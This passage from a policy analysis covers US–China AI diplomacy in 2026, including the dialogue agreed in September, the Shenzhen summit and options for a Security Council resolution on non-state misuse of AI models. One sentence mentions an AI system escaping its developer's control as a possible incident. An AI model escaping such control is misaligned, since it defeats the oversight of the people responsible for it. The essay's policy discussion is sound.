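The Brookings and Tsinghua essays appeared in January 2026. Xi and President Donald Trump had met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, and Zheng says they called for more cooperation on AI at that meeting. Zheng urged the governments to use the calmer relations expected in 2026 to revive an official dialogue and focus it on non-state actors.

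The United States and China briefly seemed to be working toward such an arrangement. After the Beijing summit of 13–15 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. But according to the newsletter, the official Chinese announcement gave no details of scope or content, and the focus on non-state actors came from Bessent.

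Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In July, before the talks, Asia Times reported that state media and many commentators in China thought Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most in the developing world. They expected more American controls on Chinese AI whatever happened at the talks.

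### The September agreement

In September the two governments held talks that *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described as their first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Bessent led the American side. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchanges within wider consultations on trade. The link to trade brought the AI talks to the attention of senior officials, but it also meant that a dispute over tariffs could disrupt them.

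Both governments published the results at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the relevant passages. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the China–US AI Dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

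The two passages match closely apart from the name, and neither mentions non-state actors. Both omit the purpose that Bessent announced in May. The general heading of risks might still cover it, but a Chinese official who did not want to discuss open-weight models could point out that the September text does not require it.

The passages also do not define "incident". If a criminal gang used an American model to attack a Chinese hospital, Washington could reasonably treat the attack as an incident or as an ordinary crime. Bessent later spoke of warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models, a description that could cover a system that escaped its developer's control as well as one that a criminal misused.

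The commitments cover only talks and setting up the channel. Neither passage requires a government to pass a law, check a user or guard a model's weights, and neither sets a penalty for failing to hold the talks. Because the commitments are political, a government that ignored them would lose some trust but would not break any rule comparable to the binding paragraphs of Resolution 1540.

At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the reporter said that China had favoured broad international cooperation on AI, including ethical standards, and had recently founded an international organisation for the purpose. The United States, the reporter said, preferred a narrow focus on safety and on warnings between particular countries, and the new arrangement looked more like the American approach. Guo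 answered that China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

Trump was more cautious about what the dialogue might lead to. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

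In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

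Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Xi said the countries should coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", along with energy and farm products, as a subject for closer cooperation. The account does not mention non-state actors or model weights. It records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but presents Xi's words on AI as an appeal.

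Bessent was more specific the next day, saying in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account includes Xi's general remark about human control but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work by 28 November.

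BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account does not mention such an agreement. No terms have been published, so there is no way to tell what the guardrails would require.

It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The presidents discussed AI, but neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks describe a separate session in which officials compared how they test models, which was the practical part of the plan.

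When the leaders met, the United States had just announced new restrictions on AI chips, which analysts expected to strain the improved relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders did not settle their disputes over chips and export controls. They still discussed AI safety, which is some evidence that it can be kept apart from those disputes. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi praised joint work against drugs, online fraud and illegal migration. China had suspended cooperation on two of these in 2022.

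In 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and kept doing so through a dispute over chips. But the one proposal that resembled Resolution 1540, Bessent's protocol on non-state actors, has not appeared in the wording that both governments published.

### What the Security Council has done on AI

The Security Council has discussed AI several times without legislating on it. It held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, under a British presidency. António Guterres, the secretary-general, warned of the damage that terrorists, criminals or governments could do with AI. Russia's representative questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. In October 2024 the Council agreed on a non-binding statement about the effects of scientific developments on peace and security. The United States chaired another meeting on AI that December.

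At a high-level debate organised by South Korea in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to bring AI under central control. None of these meetings produced a binding decision.

The General Assembly has done more, though its resolutions on AI are not binding. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. It later created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Zheng wants the United States and China to put non-state actors on the agenda of both and to clarify what states must do to prevent misuse.

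### A resolution, a protocol or parallel rules

Only a Security Council resolution could bind every state at once, including any whose data centres a gang might rent. It would need nine votes and no veto. The United States is currently the most obvious obstacle. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

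A resolution on the 1540 model would be less intrusive than the regulation Trump seemed to have in mind. It would create no international regulator, and each government would write its own law. It might require only that states punish people who knowingly supply terrorists with dangerous models, and make developers protect such models from theft. American officials could support both aims without slowing their companies. But they might fear that the Council would add broader duties later, and refusing to discuss the subject at all is easier than arguing about each addition.

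China's support is not certain either. Guo calls for a central role for the United Nations but does not say which part of it. China presents itself as a partner of developing countries, many of which disliked the Council's lawmaking in 2004 and have more influence in the General Assembly. Russia has opposed taking up digital subjects in the 1540 Committee. If a new committee also worked by consensus, any member could obstruct it in the same way.

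The second route starts with a US–China protocol that other countries join later. Zheng recommends that the two governments first agree to ban a few uses of AI, then promote those bans in regional and global forums, and finally work through the United Nations. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests similarly extending the 2024 nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia.

The Security Council has turned a deal between rivals into a rule before. On 14 September 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Less than two weeks later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to carry out the plan. The other members accepted a text that the two powers had largely settled. But that plan concerned the stockpile of one country, which was under threat of an American attack, while an AI protocol would require action from almost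 every country.

A protocol could also provide the monitoring that the incentive model requires. Each government could report what it had done about the accounts or servers in the other's complaints. After a year or two, each would know roughly whether the other was enforcing its rules. The officials who received the complaints would need authority to act on them, and this is a practical weakness on both sides. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for diplomacy on reducing AI risks, and that China has a parallel problem. Naming a national contact point, as states do under Resolution 1540, would be an easy first step.

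Other countries may resent a protocol written only by the United States and China. Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and the objections to the closed drafting of Resolution 1540 suggest that many governments would agree. The two governments could reduce this resentment by inviting some other countries to help draft the protocol, though this would slow the talks.

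MacCarthy and Schonander prefer the third route, in which each country makes its own rules and the governments compare methods. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Neither side would test a model or adopt a safeguard in return for a concession, and there would be no binding treaty or even shared norms. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls, open-model policy and access to American models off the agenda. Other countries could eventually join through networks of specialised officials that share research and have no regulatory powers.

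This is the easiest route to start on, because nobody has to win a vote or trust the other side. Under the incentive model, parallel action is enough when a measure benefits a country even if it acts alone, as protecting its best models from thieves probably does. Bargaining could only delay such a measure. But where each government would act only if the other did too, parallel rules leave both with too little policing. The two would then need to bargain, which MacCarthy and Schonander reject.

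Publishing weights is probably such a case. An American ban would achieve little if a Chinese company released a comparable model the next month, and a Chinese ban would have the same weakness, so each ban would have to depend on the other. China relies more on open models, so it would probably want something in return, most obviously access to better chips. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this exchange, and the restrictions announced just before Shenzhen suggest that Washington is not considering it.

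The three routes can be combined. The United States and China could begin immediately with parallel rules on theft and on checking customers, and use the new incident channel to exchange warnings about particular criminals. If that worked, they could offer the Security Council wording they had already tested. They would need the Council's authority mainly for countries that declined to join. Limits on publishing model weights would have to wait for a bargain that neither government has so far been willing to discuss.
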